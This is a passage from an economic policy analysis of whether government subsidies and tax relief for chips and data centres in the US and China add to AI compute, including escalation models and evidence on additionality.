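None of this would slow AI down. A subsidy could do that only if the subsidised company took something scarce from another company that would have used it better. For example, suppose a subsidy lets a weak company outbid the leading developers for a tenth of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If the company then leaves half of its new chips idle, the world has 5% less working compute than it would have had otherwise. The loss to frontier AI could be larger, because the chips that do run belong to the weak company instead of a leading developer.

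China offers the best examples of poor allocation. Chan and colleagues found that its industrial policy has distributed AI chips inefficiently among companies. They also say that Chinese developers have too little compute to both improve their models quickly and prepare for tighter American sanctions. A company that moves its work to Chinese chips may be safer from sanctions in five years but have a worse model this year.

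Rules that favour domestic chips can have the same effect. In the earlier China Telecom example, such a rule raised the cost of the same capacity by 24%, so a fixed budget would buy about 19% less compute. The company loses compute only if it could otherwise have bought American chips. Where export controls already block those chips, a Chinese chip may not replace an American one, in which case a subsidy that helps to make it adds to China's compute.

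Weak planning can also lead to duplicate or badly built facilities. In *China's AI industrial policy*, a summary of the RAND report, lead author Chan (2025) says that China's national computing network has had trouble with poorly built data centres. The Wire China tells Americans who envy Beijing's long-term planning that China also struggles to design and carry out coherent strategies for its most important industries.

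Overproduction is another risk. DiPippo and colleagues warn that if Chinese manufacturers keep producing more than their home market can absorb, they will have to sell the surplus abroad, and other governments will respond with tariffs and industrial policies of their own. Solar panels are the usual example. But a glut of chips would also make compute cheaper for AI developers, so a subsidy can be a poor investment for the government and still speed up AI.

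In this view, governments subsidise and one may follow another, but the subsidies may be wasted or even slow AI down. They are wasted if the money buys little working compute, or if the compute goes to companies that use it poorly. They slow AI down only if the harm to companies that would use the compute better exceeds whatever the subsidised companies add. That is most plausible while memory, advanced chips or power are scarce.

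### There is no subsidy race

Those who doubt that there is a race point first to private spending. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan noted that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while America's four main hyperscalers planned to spend about twelve times as much in 2026 alone. The hyperscalers were spending their own money to win customers from one another, and would have had strong reasons to build even without support from Washington.

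The two governments also describe different goals. Chan finds that Chinese policymakers are not focused on winning a race to AGI, although some Chinese companies are. The policymakers want an AI industry that can survive American sanctions and raise productivity in factories, hospitals and government offices. China's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025 shortly after the White House's own AI plan, mentions neither competition nor the United States. Its main targets are for AI use, such as 70% "deep integration" in six areas by 2027. Some analysts doubt that such documents reflect Beijing's real aims.

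The White House called its plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that calling it a race is misleading, because the two countries are following different paths to leadership in AI. An essay in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line, short of one country conquering the other. If that is right, a government gains less from reaching a particular milestone a few months early, and has less reason to match every increase in its rival's budget.

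If China subsidises chips because it cannot buy them abroad, it would probably have done so even if the United States had not given Intel a grant. The United States may still have caused the Chinese spending, but through its export controls rather than its subsidies.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, offers an explanation for why so many people in Washington talk about a race. It has argued since 2019 that the idea helps those companies get what they want from government, and it set out the argument at length in *US-China AI Race* (2023).

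At first, companies mainly used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing in Congress, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook said that new competition laws would threaten national security. Twelve former defence officials sent Congress a similar warning. The news site Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

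AI Now also pointed out that while the companies warned that regulation would help China, Beijing was taking tougher action against its own national technology champions, including Alibaba and Tencent.

By 2025 the AI Now Institute thought that talk of a race had entered a new phase, which it called "AI arms race 2.0". Companies were now using this talk to win public investment and subsidies as well as to avoid rules. The institute argued that they were becoming so strategically important that the government would feel obliged to rescue them if the AI boom collapsed. OpenAI had threatened to move its business abroad if it did not get enough support. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that companies were "winning government favors by promising unsubstantiated technologies".

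Some later events fit this account. OpenAI, for example, cited the contest with China when it asked for the wider tax credit in October 2025. Other developments fit it less well. Full expensing is open to businesses of every kind, and the race has been costly for some of the companies AI Now had in mind, because export controls cut off much of Nvidia's Chinese market.

AI Now gives good evidence that companies have used the idea of a race for their own ends, but that does not show that the officials who accepted it were insincere or wrong. Some people in the Biden administration had their own reasons to fear China's progress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first might gain a lasting advantage. At least one of them had previously studied the risk of human extinction.

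The argument about lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no race. If companies persuade Washington to spend more by pointing to China, then fear of China has raised American subsidies, even if the fear is exaggerated. Beijing may then react to what Washington does, and the race could become real. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warns that treating AI as a contest between two sides wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to join in.

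To deny that there is a subsidy race, it is enough to reject the second link, the other government's response.

### Where the views disagree

Some of these views could be true at the same time. American tax breaks might mainly decide which state gets a data centre, while Chinese grants pay for fabs that private investors would not have built. A loss-making Chinese chip company might waste public money for years and later supply cheap compute. The views differ most on whether governments respond to each other and whether their money adds to total investment.

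| Link | Speeds up AI | Mainly moves capacity | Wastes or slows | No subsidy race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One government subsidises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but private money dominates in the US |
| 2. The other responds with more support | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| 3. Investment rises that would not have happened anyway | Yes | Locally, but little worldwide | Some, often in poor projects | Little in the US |
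| 4. The money becomes working compute | Yes | Yes | Only partly | No shared position |
| 5. The compute speeds up frontier AI | Yes | Yes, but subsidies add little compute | Weakly, or weaker users displace better ones | No shared position |

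## Do subsidies in one country bring on subsidies in the other?

In theory, both governments have a reason to subsidise chips, but much less reason to keep raising the amount. In practice, one country very often subsidises a product soon after another does. Most studies of this pattern can't show that the first subsidy caused the second. In AI chips, China seems to be responding more to American export controls than to American subsidies.

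### Why both governments might subsidise

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company make similar AI chips and sell them to buyers in other countries. A chip costs $40,000 to make. Without subsidies, each company sells 20,000 chips at $60,000 each and makes a profit of $400 million. Each government can pay its own company $12,000 per chip. The table shows each country's gain, which is its company's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

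| | China pays nothing | China subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| US pays nothing | US $400m, China $400m | US $256m, China $448m |
| US subsidises | US $448m, China $256m | US $288m, China $288m |

The United States does better by subsidising whether or not China does. It gets $448 million instead of $400 million if China does not subsidise, and $288 million instead of $256 million if China does. China faces the same choice, so both subsidise and get $288 million each, although each would have got $400 million if neither had subsidised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

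The numbers come from a simple version of a model that the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer published in 1985 to explain how an export subsidy could pay for itself. In this example, buyers take 1,000 more chips for every $1,000 off the price. The subsidy makes it profitable for the American company to raise its output to 28,000 chips. The Chinese company expects the price to fall, so it cuts its output to 16,000. The American company then earns $784 million, of which taxpayers supplied $336 million. The US is $48 million better off because its company has taken profitable sales from its rival.

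When both governments subsidise, the two companies sell 48,000 chips instead of 40,000, an increase of 20%, and the price falls to $52,000. Both countries lose money, but a subsidy war could still add to the world's compute if fabs have the capacity to make the extra chips.

The model is less helpful in explaining escalation. In this example, the best American subsidy is $15,000 per chip minus a quarter of China's subsidy, because the more China subsidises, the less profit is left to win. If China pays $12,000 per chip, the best American subsidy is also $12,000. Both governments subsidise, but a rise on one side should lead to a small cut on the other. A government needs another motive to keep raising its subsidy in response, such as the fear of falling behind a military rival.

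Even the profit motive for matching a rival's subsidies weakens if the two chip markets are separate. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing's draft data-centre plan would reserve most of the core technology for Chinese suppliers. The separation may not be complete, since the companies might still compete in the Gulf or South-East Asia. But if Huawei sold only in China and Nvidia only outside it, neither country's subsidies would take sales from the other's company, and neither country would lose profits by not responding. Each government might still want cheaper chips for its own AI developers, but its reason to respond to the other's subsidies would be the compute itself and what a rival could do with it.

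### How one increase could lead to another

Between the world wars the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed a model of arms races, which suits this second motive better. A simple version for subsidies has two equations:

- US subsidy = a + b × Chinese subsidy
- Chinese subsidy = c + d × US subsidy

The fixed parts, a and c, are what each government would spend regardless of the other, for example to create jobs or guard against shortages. The fractions b and d measure how strongly each responds to the other's spending. If b is 0.5, the United States adds 50 cents for every extra dollar China spends.

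Suppose b and d are both 0.5, and the United States adds $10 billion for reasons of its own. China responds with $5 billion, the United States adds another $2.5 billion, China adds $1.25 billion, and so on. American subsidies end up $13.3 billion higher and Chinese subsidies $6.7 billion higher, a combined increase of $20 billion. In general, the first country's total increase is its original increase divided by (1 − b × d).

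| b (US response) | d (Chinese response) | Final US increase | Final Chinese increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $52.6 billion | $47.4 billion |
| 1 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Subsidies escalate without limit only if b times d is at least 1, so one government can overreact without starting a spiral. If China added $1.50 for every American dollar but the United States added only 20 cents for every Chinese dollar, the same $10 billion would lead to total increases of $14.3 billion in the United States and $21.4 billion in China, and then subsidies would stop rising.

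### How often one subsidy follows another

Subsidies in one country do seem to bring on subsidies in the other. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (2023), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that when China, the European Union or the United States subsidises a product, there is a 74% chance that another of the three will subsidise the same product within a year.

The data come from Global Trade Alert, a project that records trade and industrial policies around the world. In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, Martín Espejo (2026), one of the project's analysts, measured what share of each power's subsidies came within twelve months after another power's subsidies for the same product. Between 2009 and 2016 the share was roughly one-third to two-thirds, depending on the pair. After 2020 it often exceeded 60% to 80%, especially when China or the United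 States had subsidised the product first.

Evenett and Martín Espejo (2024) found in *Carbon Copies* that, for low-carbon products, the EU almost always followed a Chinese or American measure with a subsidy within two years, and the United States followed at least 60% of the time. They also considered whether this might be a coincidence and what evidence would support that conclusion.

A subsidy in one country can often be followed by one elsewhere within a year even if no government is responding to another. Suppose one power subsidises a product, and the other two between them subsidise the same product at random, once every nine months on average. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 74%. Awards can easily be that frequent. Evenett and Martín Espejo's data contain 3,209 subsidy awards for low-carbon products in less than eight years, which is more than one a day.

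The same arithmetic could explain much of the rise after 2020. Martín Espejo counted around 1,100 industrial measures a year before 2020 and nearly 1,900 by 2022–24. If subsidies were timed at random and half of them came within a year of another country's at the old pace, about 70% would do so at the new pace, even if governments had become no more responsive.

The product categories, which are customs codes, are also broad. The code for processors covers both AI chips and the controllers in washing machines, so a Chinese grant for one and an American grant for the other would count as a match.

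Governments may also react to the same event. The pandemic exposed how much both countries depended on foreign suppliers, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to concern about this dependence. If a chip shortage leads two governments to subsidise fabs, one will announce its programme first, and the other will seem to be responding to it.

In *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) collected 34,248 policy measures from 2009 to 2023 and tested whether governments added more support for a product when its big exporters already had many policies in place. They controlled for anything that affects a product everywhere in the same year, such as a global shortage, and for each country's general enthusiasm for intervention that year.

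More support abroad went with fewer new measures at home in every period tested up to 2014–20. The link turned positive in 2015–21 and grew stronger after that. The coefficient was −0.31 in the earliest period and +0.45 in the latest. This is the best evidence that governments began to match one another's support around 2020.

The link between one country's subsidies and another's is still fragile. When Evenett and colleagues split the data at 2020 and allowed richer and poorer countries to differ, the link after 2020 was no longer statistically significant. The method also has little variation to work with, because two countries that make the same product face almost the same foreign subsidies in any year. And the results are averages across 75 jurisdictions and thousands of products, so the response in chips could be strong or absent.

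Baquié, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Innovation*, come closer to showing cause and effect, although they study patents. They needed to predict a country's protectionist policies from something unrelated to its own inventors, so they used policies in other industries in politically distant countries (those that vote differently at the United Nations). These predicted the country's policies well for 2009–19, which suggests that governments retaliate. Evenett and colleagues found the opposite relationship for much of the same period, but they compared policies for the same product. Both findings could be right if governments responded to a rival's support by helping a different industry.

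But the prediction worked poorly for policies that support young industries. Baquié and colleagues think governments usually adopt these policies for their own strategic reasons. China's support for AI chips looks much more like help for a young industry than retaliation.

### Tariffs instead of subsidies

A government can also respond to a foreign subsidy by taxing imports of the subsidised product. Martín Espejo (2025), in *The Architecture of Defensive Responses*, studied how often tariffs followed subsidies to companies between 2017 and 2025. American tariffs followed 44% of Chinese subsidies for the same product within two years, and 21% within six months. Chinese tariffs followed 42% of American subsidies within two years.

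These figures probably overstate deliberate retaliation too. In 2018–19 and again in 2025, the two countries put tariffs on a very wide range of each other's goods. Each of those tariffs counts as a response to any subsidy for the same product in the previous two years, even if the officials who set the tariff didn't know about the subsidy.

*Tariffs versus Subsidies* (Rickard, 2025) reports that the United States raised tariffs in 2025 to their highest rates in more than a century, while the Trump administration distanced itself from existing subsidy programmes. The move away from subsidies was only partial in chips, because Congress raised the tax credit for chip plants that same year. The choice between tariffs and subsidies matters for the pace of AI, because a subsidy for a chip plant may eventually add to the supply of chips, whereas a tariff on imported servers makes American data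 centres more expensive straight away.

On trade grounds, the United States has more reason to respond than China does. In *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) estimated how subsidies changed between 2015 and 2023 and put the changes into a model of world trade in which industries become more productive as they grow. In the model, China's subsidies alone raise its exports in strategic sectors by about 12% in the long run, while American subsidies alone raise American exports in those sectors by about 2%. Without the productivity gains, China's increase would be about half as big.

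In Rotunno and colleagues' model, when every country subsidises, China's electronics exports rise by about 20%, and American and European electronics exports fall by as much as 7%. The world ends up slightly worse off, because the subsidies cost more than they add to wages. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, but the damage is uneven. If governments responded in proportion to lost exports, b would be well above d. However, the model covers the harm that subsidies do to competitors, not how governments react to it, and its electronics sector includes far more than AI chips.

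### What the two governments were responding to in chips

China set up its chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 published Made in China 2025, a plan to rely less on foreign technology in ten advanced industries. The American CHIPS Act followed in 2022. Lin and Zhu (2025) write in *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy* that the Act explicitly aimed to make supply chains more resilient and to counter China's growing influence in advanced technology. The Act was therefore partly a response to China, but it came eight years after the chip fund, so a study that looked only for responses within twelve months would miss the connection.

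Chinese subsidies were only part of what worried Congress. American companies depended on fabs in Taiwan, which would have been a risk even if China had never subsidised chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association also campaigned for the Act's manufacturing incentives.

Lin and Zhu also tested how much rivalry and lobbying affected earlier federal subsidies, using about 2.5 million yearly records of large American firms from 2010 to 2021. In a typical year, 0.35% of the firms received a federal subsidy. Being in an industry targeted by Made in China 2025 raised a firm's chance by 0.17 percentage points, or about half. Lobbying had a larger effect, raising the chance by 0.21 points for firms that had lobbied on bills sponsored by Democrats and by 0.28 points for those that had lobbied on bills sponsored by Republicans.

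This evidence supports both rivalry and lobbying as explanations for American subsidies. The evidence for rivalry is weaker, because the records begin five years before China published its plan. Part of the pattern may arise because both governments favour aerospace, robotics and other advanced industries. The data also end before the CHIPS Act.

China's early spending came before the CHIPS Act and the toughest export controls, so Beijing had reasons of its own. The timing of its later spending fits better with a response to US policy. The fund's second phase came in October 2019, five months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei. The third came in May 2024, after both the CHIPS Act and the export controls of October 2022, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two.

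The pattern of China's subsidies suggests that they respond more to American export bans than to American subsidies. China has concentrated its support on replacing things that it cannot reliably buy, including AI chips. A ban on Nvidia's best chips creates that need and also gives Huawei customers who cannot buy elsewhere, while an American grant to Intel does neither.

So d may be small for American subsidies while Chinese spending responds strongly to American controls. That would still allow a kind of race in which the US tightens its controls, China pays for substitutes, and the US, alarmed by progress on those substitutes, adds new controls or subsidies. In that case, a new export control could bring on more Chinese spending than another CHIPS Act would.

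### Whether Beijing wants artificial general intelligence

China's response also depends on what its leaders want from AI. Chan, the RAND researcher, finds that they are not focused on winning a race to AGI. Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. He argues that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party, and that its strategy is both to pursue AGI and to spread AI through the economy.

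His best evidence is a series of official programmes. A 2017 national plan listed the theory of general AI as a research subject. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for AGI. The city published measures in 2023 to find new routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain, and Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in 2025. These programmes strongly suggest that the Chinese state is interested in AGI. But a government can pay for AGI research for years without trying to reach AGI first, so the programmes are also consistent with RAND's reading.

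Other parts of the argument are weaker. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and some of Johnson's examples are competitions for practical uses of it. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. Johnson treats this as a sign that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy, but the ministry's words would also cover an ordinary chatbot that helps to run a factory. His boldest quotation about AGI comes from the head of Alibaba, not from an official.

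President Xi Jinping's speech to the party leadership in April 2025 fits either reading, because he both urged China to gain the advantage in AI and called for hardware and software that are "autonomous and controllable".

Even if Johnson is right, his history does not describe a subsidy race, because none of its steps is a reaction to an American subsidy. It starts in 2017, and its turning point is the success of a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025. If China has long wanted AGI, that would raise c, the amount it spends whatever the United States does. It might raise d later, if Beijing came to believe that American companies were about to build AGI first.

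### How far escalation could go

Nobody has measured b and d in dollars, because most of the studies count policies, not money. The three cases below are therefore based on judgement.

China has committed about $98 billion to its chip fund, and the United States has awarded about $31.7 billion in CHIPS grants. If the grants were entirely a response to the fund, a crude estimate of b would be about 0.3. The estimate would be lower if the United States also had other reasons for the grants, and higher if it included the tax credit.

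If a quarter of the fund's third phase, or about $12 billion, was a response to the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories, d would also be about 0.3. That estimate is probably too high if export controls were the main cause of the third phase.

| Case | b | d | Total after the US adds $10 billion | Total after China adds $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 0.1 | 0 | $10 billion | $11 billion |
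| Middle | 0.3 | 0.1 | $11.3 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Strong response | 0.5 | 0.3 | $15.3 billion | $17.6 billion |

In the middle case, rivalry adds 13% to an American subsidy increase and 34% to a Chinese one. Even in the strong case, b times d is only 0.15, far below the 1 needed for a spiral.

A shortage of public money has done little to slow subsidies so far. Martín Espejo found that subsidies kept growing in all three big economies while government debt rose. Trade law is unlikely to slow them much either. CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy, expects major economies to keep their strategic subsidies.

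Import duties reduce the benefit of subsidies. Feng, Li and colleagues studied Chinese manufacturers whose exports faced foreign duties against subsidised or unfairly cheap goods. A subsidy worth an extra 1% of a firm's output raised its revenue over five years by 1.2% without the duties and by 0.9% with them. Duties should therefore discourage subsidies for solar panels more than for AI chips, because Chinese chipmakers can sell to data centres at home, where foreign duties don't apply.

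American politics may be a stronger limit. Opposition to tax breaks for data centres is growing, and the chip credit is about to close to new projects, so American support could fall while China's rises. The US government also has less need to match China's subsidies dollar for dollar, because American companies are spending so much of their own money. Export controls keep China from buying some of the most useful machines, however much its government is willing to pay.

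These limits hold only as long as the two governments see the contest roughly as they do now. Evenett and colleagues found a change of sign around 2020, which suggests that responses can shift within a few years. If leaders in both countries became convinced that a few months' lead in AI would bring lasting military superiority, b and d could rise far above the values in the table.

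## How much subsidised investment would have happened anyway?

Even an intense subsidy race would do little to speed up AI if companies spent the money on facilities they were going to build anyway. Most of the data-centre investment that gets American tax relief would probably have happened without it. Chip plants get far more generous support, but without it companies would probably have built many of them in Asia instead. Chinese state money may add more investment per dollar, though the evidence for China is much thinner.

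### What full expensing is worth

Without full expensing, an American company deducts the cost of servers over six tax years. The table shows the deductions on that schedule for one dollar spent on servers, with later deductions discounted at 8% a year.

| Years after purchase | Share of cost deducted | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 32% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 11.52% | 9.1% |
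| 4 | 11.52% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5.76% | 3.9% |
| Total | 100% | 87.6% |

The ordinary deductions are worth 87.6% as much as an immediate deduction. Full expensing adds the remaining 12.4 cents of deductions per dollar, which saves the company 2.6 cents at a 21% tax rate. On $100 million of servers, the gain is $2.6 million, slightly less than in the earlier example with equal yearly deductions. Even a company that discounts future money at 15% gains only 4.3 cents per dollar.

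The credit for chip plants is worth 35 cents per dollar, about 13 times as much as a 2.6% discount. A 35% discount may well change a company's plans, while one of 2.6% matters only if the project was already close to breaking even.

In one Tax Foundation model, a $1 billion data centre brings in $220 million a year and costs $40 million a year to run. It would return 9.77% a year under the ordinary depreciation schedule and 10.56% with full expensing for equipment. A company that requires a 10% return would build only with full expensing. One that requires 9% would build either way, and one that requires 12% would not build at all.

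In the same model, small changes in costs or revenue could outweigh the tax rule. If the data centre's running costs rise by $1.1 million a year, its return falls by 0.13 percentage points. At that rate, full expensing is worth about as much to the owner as an extra $6.7 million a year, or 3% more revenue. If the owner is unsure whether AI companies will pay 30% more or 30% less for computing in three years' time, that uncertainty matters more than the tax rule.

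### How much investment responds

Full expensing cuts the after-tax cost of a dollar of servers from 81.6 cents to 79 cents, or by 3.2%. Economists disagree about how much more companies buy when capital becomes cheaper. The table applies four estimates to that 3.2%. The last column gives local additionality, the share that is new to the United States.

| Estimate | Extra investment for each 1% off the cost | Extra investment in servers | Local additionality |
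|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, midpoint | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Chodorow-Reich, whole economy in the long run | 0.65–1.7% | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Hartley and colleagues | 2.1% | 7% | 6% |
| Zwick and Mahon, largest firms | about 4.4% | 14% | 12% |

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives the highest figure and uses the most detailed data, the tax returns of more than 120,000 American firms during two earlier rounds of faster deductions. The change benefited industries that buy long-lived equipment, such as telephone lines, much more than industries that buy computers, so the paper compares investment in the two groups. It estimates that the relief raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in 2001–04 and 16.9% in 2008–10.

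Responses varied widely between firms. Small firms responded about twice as strongly as big ones, and firms with little cash responded 2.6 times as strongly as those with plenty. Firms with no taxable profit did not respond at all. This makes such subsidies a less promising way to speed up AI, because the largest buyers of AI servers are big, profitable companies that usually have plenty of cash.

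Even the large-firm figure is probably too high for AI in 2026. Zwick and Mahon compared firms with one another, so their method cannot detect a rise in equipment prices that affects every firm. Both periods they studied included recessions, when suppliers had spare capacity, whereas in 2026 the hyperscalers are competing for scarce chips and power.

Hartley, Hassett and Rauh (2025), in *Firm Investment and the User Cost of Capital*, compared investment in different types of equipment and buildings before and after the 2017 tax law. They estimate that investment responds about three times as strongly to the cost of capital as the Congressional Budget Office assumes. The Congressional Research Service disputes this estimate in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), because investment in power plants and grids grew strongly in those years and may have driven the result. Hartley and colleagues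 calculated that the law made such structures 10% cheaper to own, but the Service's model shows them becoming 1% more expensive because regulated utilities lost the faster deductions.

But the Service's midpoint may be too low. Chodorow-Reich (2026), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, argues that economists have confused different measurements for 60 years. The Service relies on studies that estimate how far a firm replaces workers with machines while its sales stay the same. But a firm with cheaper machines also sells more, so it buys even more machines. A single firm's capital might therefore grow by 3% or more in the long run for each 1% off the cost. When every firm gets the same relief, they compete for the same workers, and the figure falls to between 0.65% and 1.7%.

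Chodorow-Reich's range is the most suitable of the four for a permanent national rule. It implies that between 2% and 5% of the subsidised investment would not have happened without the subsidy. He notes that investment would respond less if the supply of capital goods were limited, as the supply of AI chips is.

Forecasts for the whole 2025 tax law are also modest. The Congressional Research Service expects the law to raise business investment by 0.7% to 2.0%. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates that the law's main business provisions would raise investment 1.5% by 2035, but that the whole law would raise it only 1%, because the government's extra borrowing would crowd out some private investment.

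Demand has increased AI investment by much more than that. The four biggest spenders raised their combined investment forecast for 2026 by more than 12% between January and October, while the tax rule stayed the same.

### Relief for money already spent

Congress passed full expensing in July 2025 but applied it to purchases made since 19 January. Its Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that relief for purchases made before the law passed would cost $16 billion in 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Publishes New Independent Analysis Revealing Republican “Bonus Depreciation” Tax Break*, 2025). Steve Wamhoff of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, called this relief a windfall, saying "You cannot change what a company did in the past" (Common Dreams, 2025).

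Companies knew in the spring of 2025 that Congress might restore full expensing, and some may have bought equipment in the hope that it would. Zwick and Mahon note that lawmakers backdated an earlier round of relief so that firms wouldn't postpone purchases while Congress debated. Such backdating prevents a delay that the debate itself would have caused, but it doesn't pay for anything that companies had not already planned.

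The companies' lasting gain is also much smaller than $16 billion, because they will pay most of that money in tax later. For servers, full expensing cuts the first year's tax by 16.8 cents per dollar spent, but only 2.6 cents of that is a lasting gain. If all the backdated relief had been for servers, the companies' lasting gain would have been about $2.5 billion.

Companies also get the relief on new purchases they would have made anyway. If 5% of subsidised investment is additional, the other 95% still earns the relief. Corporations with more than $1 billion in yearly income claimed over 80% of these deductions between 2018 and 2022, according to the same Joint Committee figures, so most of the relief goes to the kind of firm that Zwick and Mahon found least responsive.

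### Does the extra cash help companies build?

Defenders of full expensing reply that 2.6 cents understates its value, because a company that cannot easily borrow may care much more about the 16.8 cents it saves straight away. Zwick and Mahon's results support this, since cash-poor firms responded most and firms borrowed more to pay for the extra equipment.

The hyperscalers' tax savings are also large. Microsoft saved close to $12 billion in federal tax in 2025 through faster deductions and Amazon saved $6.5 billion, according to an analyst quoted by Groz (2026). *Big Tech's big Trump tax win* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports a saving of $5 billion for Meta and suggests that such relief helps sustain the companies' AI spending. These savings total $23.5 billion, or about 4% of what the three companies expect to invest in 2026.

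A shortage of cash does not seem to have held these companies back. The four largest spenders kept raising their budgets even though the cash they had left after investment fell by about 70% in the year to September 2026. They could do so by borrowing or drawing on reserves. Groz reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together held close to half a trillion dollars in cash.

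For a company like Microsoft, the benefit of getting cash early through tax relief is the interest it saves. If it would otherwise borrow $12 billion at 5%, it saves $600 million in a year, or 0.4% of its planned investment. The benefit could become much larger if lenders lost confidence in AI, because tax relief might then allow some projects to continue that would otherwise stop.

Some hyperscalers may also end up with no tax bill left to reduce. Amazon's federal tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, on profits of $89 billion, according to Zeballos-Roig. Once a company's bill reaches zero, buying another server saves it no tax that year, and it has to carry the deduction forward.

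AI developers without taxable profits are already in that position. They may need cash more than any other company, but full expensing gives them none when they buy equipment. They can benefit indirectly if a profitable company buys the servers, takes the deduction and passes on some of the saving through lower rent. But while computing power is scarce, the owner has little reason to lower the rent.

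The Tax Foundation suggests letting companies without profits sell their deductions to companies that can use them. This would direct money to the companies whose investment is likely to respond most, and it would probably speed up AI development more than the present rule does. Owners of chip plants don't need profits to benefit from their subsidy, because they can take the 35% credit in cash.

### State tax breaks and where data centres go

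A state exemption from a 6% sales tax makes servers 5.7% cheaper. Evaluators disagree widely about how many data centres each state gains from such an exemption.

Virginia has the longest series of official reviews. Its tax exemption for data centres dates from 2010. By 2017 it had saved companies $417 million, more than a fifth of the state's spending on incentives, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *JLARC and the Virginia Cloud*. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies that used the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Some data centres had gone to North Carolina before Virginia widened its tax break.

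The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reached almost the reverse result. University of Georgia researchers attributed 30% of the state's data centres to the exemption and concluded that the other 70% would exist without it. The state gave up $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year. For each dollar of relief for data centres the exemption attracted, it gave $2.33 to data centres that would have come anyway.

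Both numbers are higher than the economist Timothy Bartik's estimate of 2% to 25% for business incentives in general. Data centres may be easier to attract than most businesses because they need few workers and can serve customers from far away. They also spend an unusually large part of their budget on equipment, which the exemption covers.

Still, 90% looks too high for a large site today. Industry representatives unanimously told JLARC, for its report *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), that ending the exemption would damage the state's ability to attract data centres, according to News-Press NOW. But they have an interest in keeping the exemption. Virginia also has advantages that other states cannot copy quickly, such as a dense fibre network and many existing data centres to connect to.

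This estimate strongly affects whether a tax break appears to pay for itself. *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (Cardinal News, 2026) reports that JLARC's reviews credit the exemption with $6.1 of labour income for every $1 of tax given up, making it Virginia's second-best incentive. If that calculation uses the 90% share, using Georgia's 30% instead would reduce the $6.1 to about $2.

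All these figures describe what one state gains, often from another. If Georgia's exemption wins 30 of every 100 data centres, and 28 of those would have gone to Virginia or Texas, only two are new to the country. But a company can now avoid sales tax in more than two dozen states, so together the exemptions act as a national discount of about 5.7%. With Chodorow-Reich's range of responses, that discount would raise investment in servers by roughly 4% to 10%. States that are only trying to take data centres from one another may therefore add more to American compute than full expensing does.

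One of JLARC's options is to let the exemption expire in 2035 to slow the growth of the industry and its electricity demand in Virginia, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. That might relieve Virginia's grid, but much of the growth would go elsewhere.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the most important test of whether subsidies for fabs add to the world's supply of AI chips. The company announced the first one in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, although it was already counting on federal and state support. The Commerce Department later awarded TSMC $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend, and TSMC can also claim the tax credit. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned spending to $165 billion without a new grant, while the Trump administration was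 threatening tariffs on foreign chips.

Much of the subsidised investment in the US would probably not have been made there without subsidies. Before 2020 TSMC made nearly all its advanced chips in Taiwan, where it can build faster and more cheaply, and it had shown little interest in making them elsewhere. But subsidies weren't its only reason to build in Arizona. American customers wanted a supplier outside Taiwan, and the threat of tariffs gave TSMC another reason, at no cost to the Treasury.

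Global additionality is probably much lower. TSMC plans its capacity around expected orders. A grant in Arizona helps determine where TSMC makes wafers, but it does not make Nvidia or Apple want more of them. If TSMC had not built in Arizona, it would have had a strong reason to build most of the same capacity in Taiwan.

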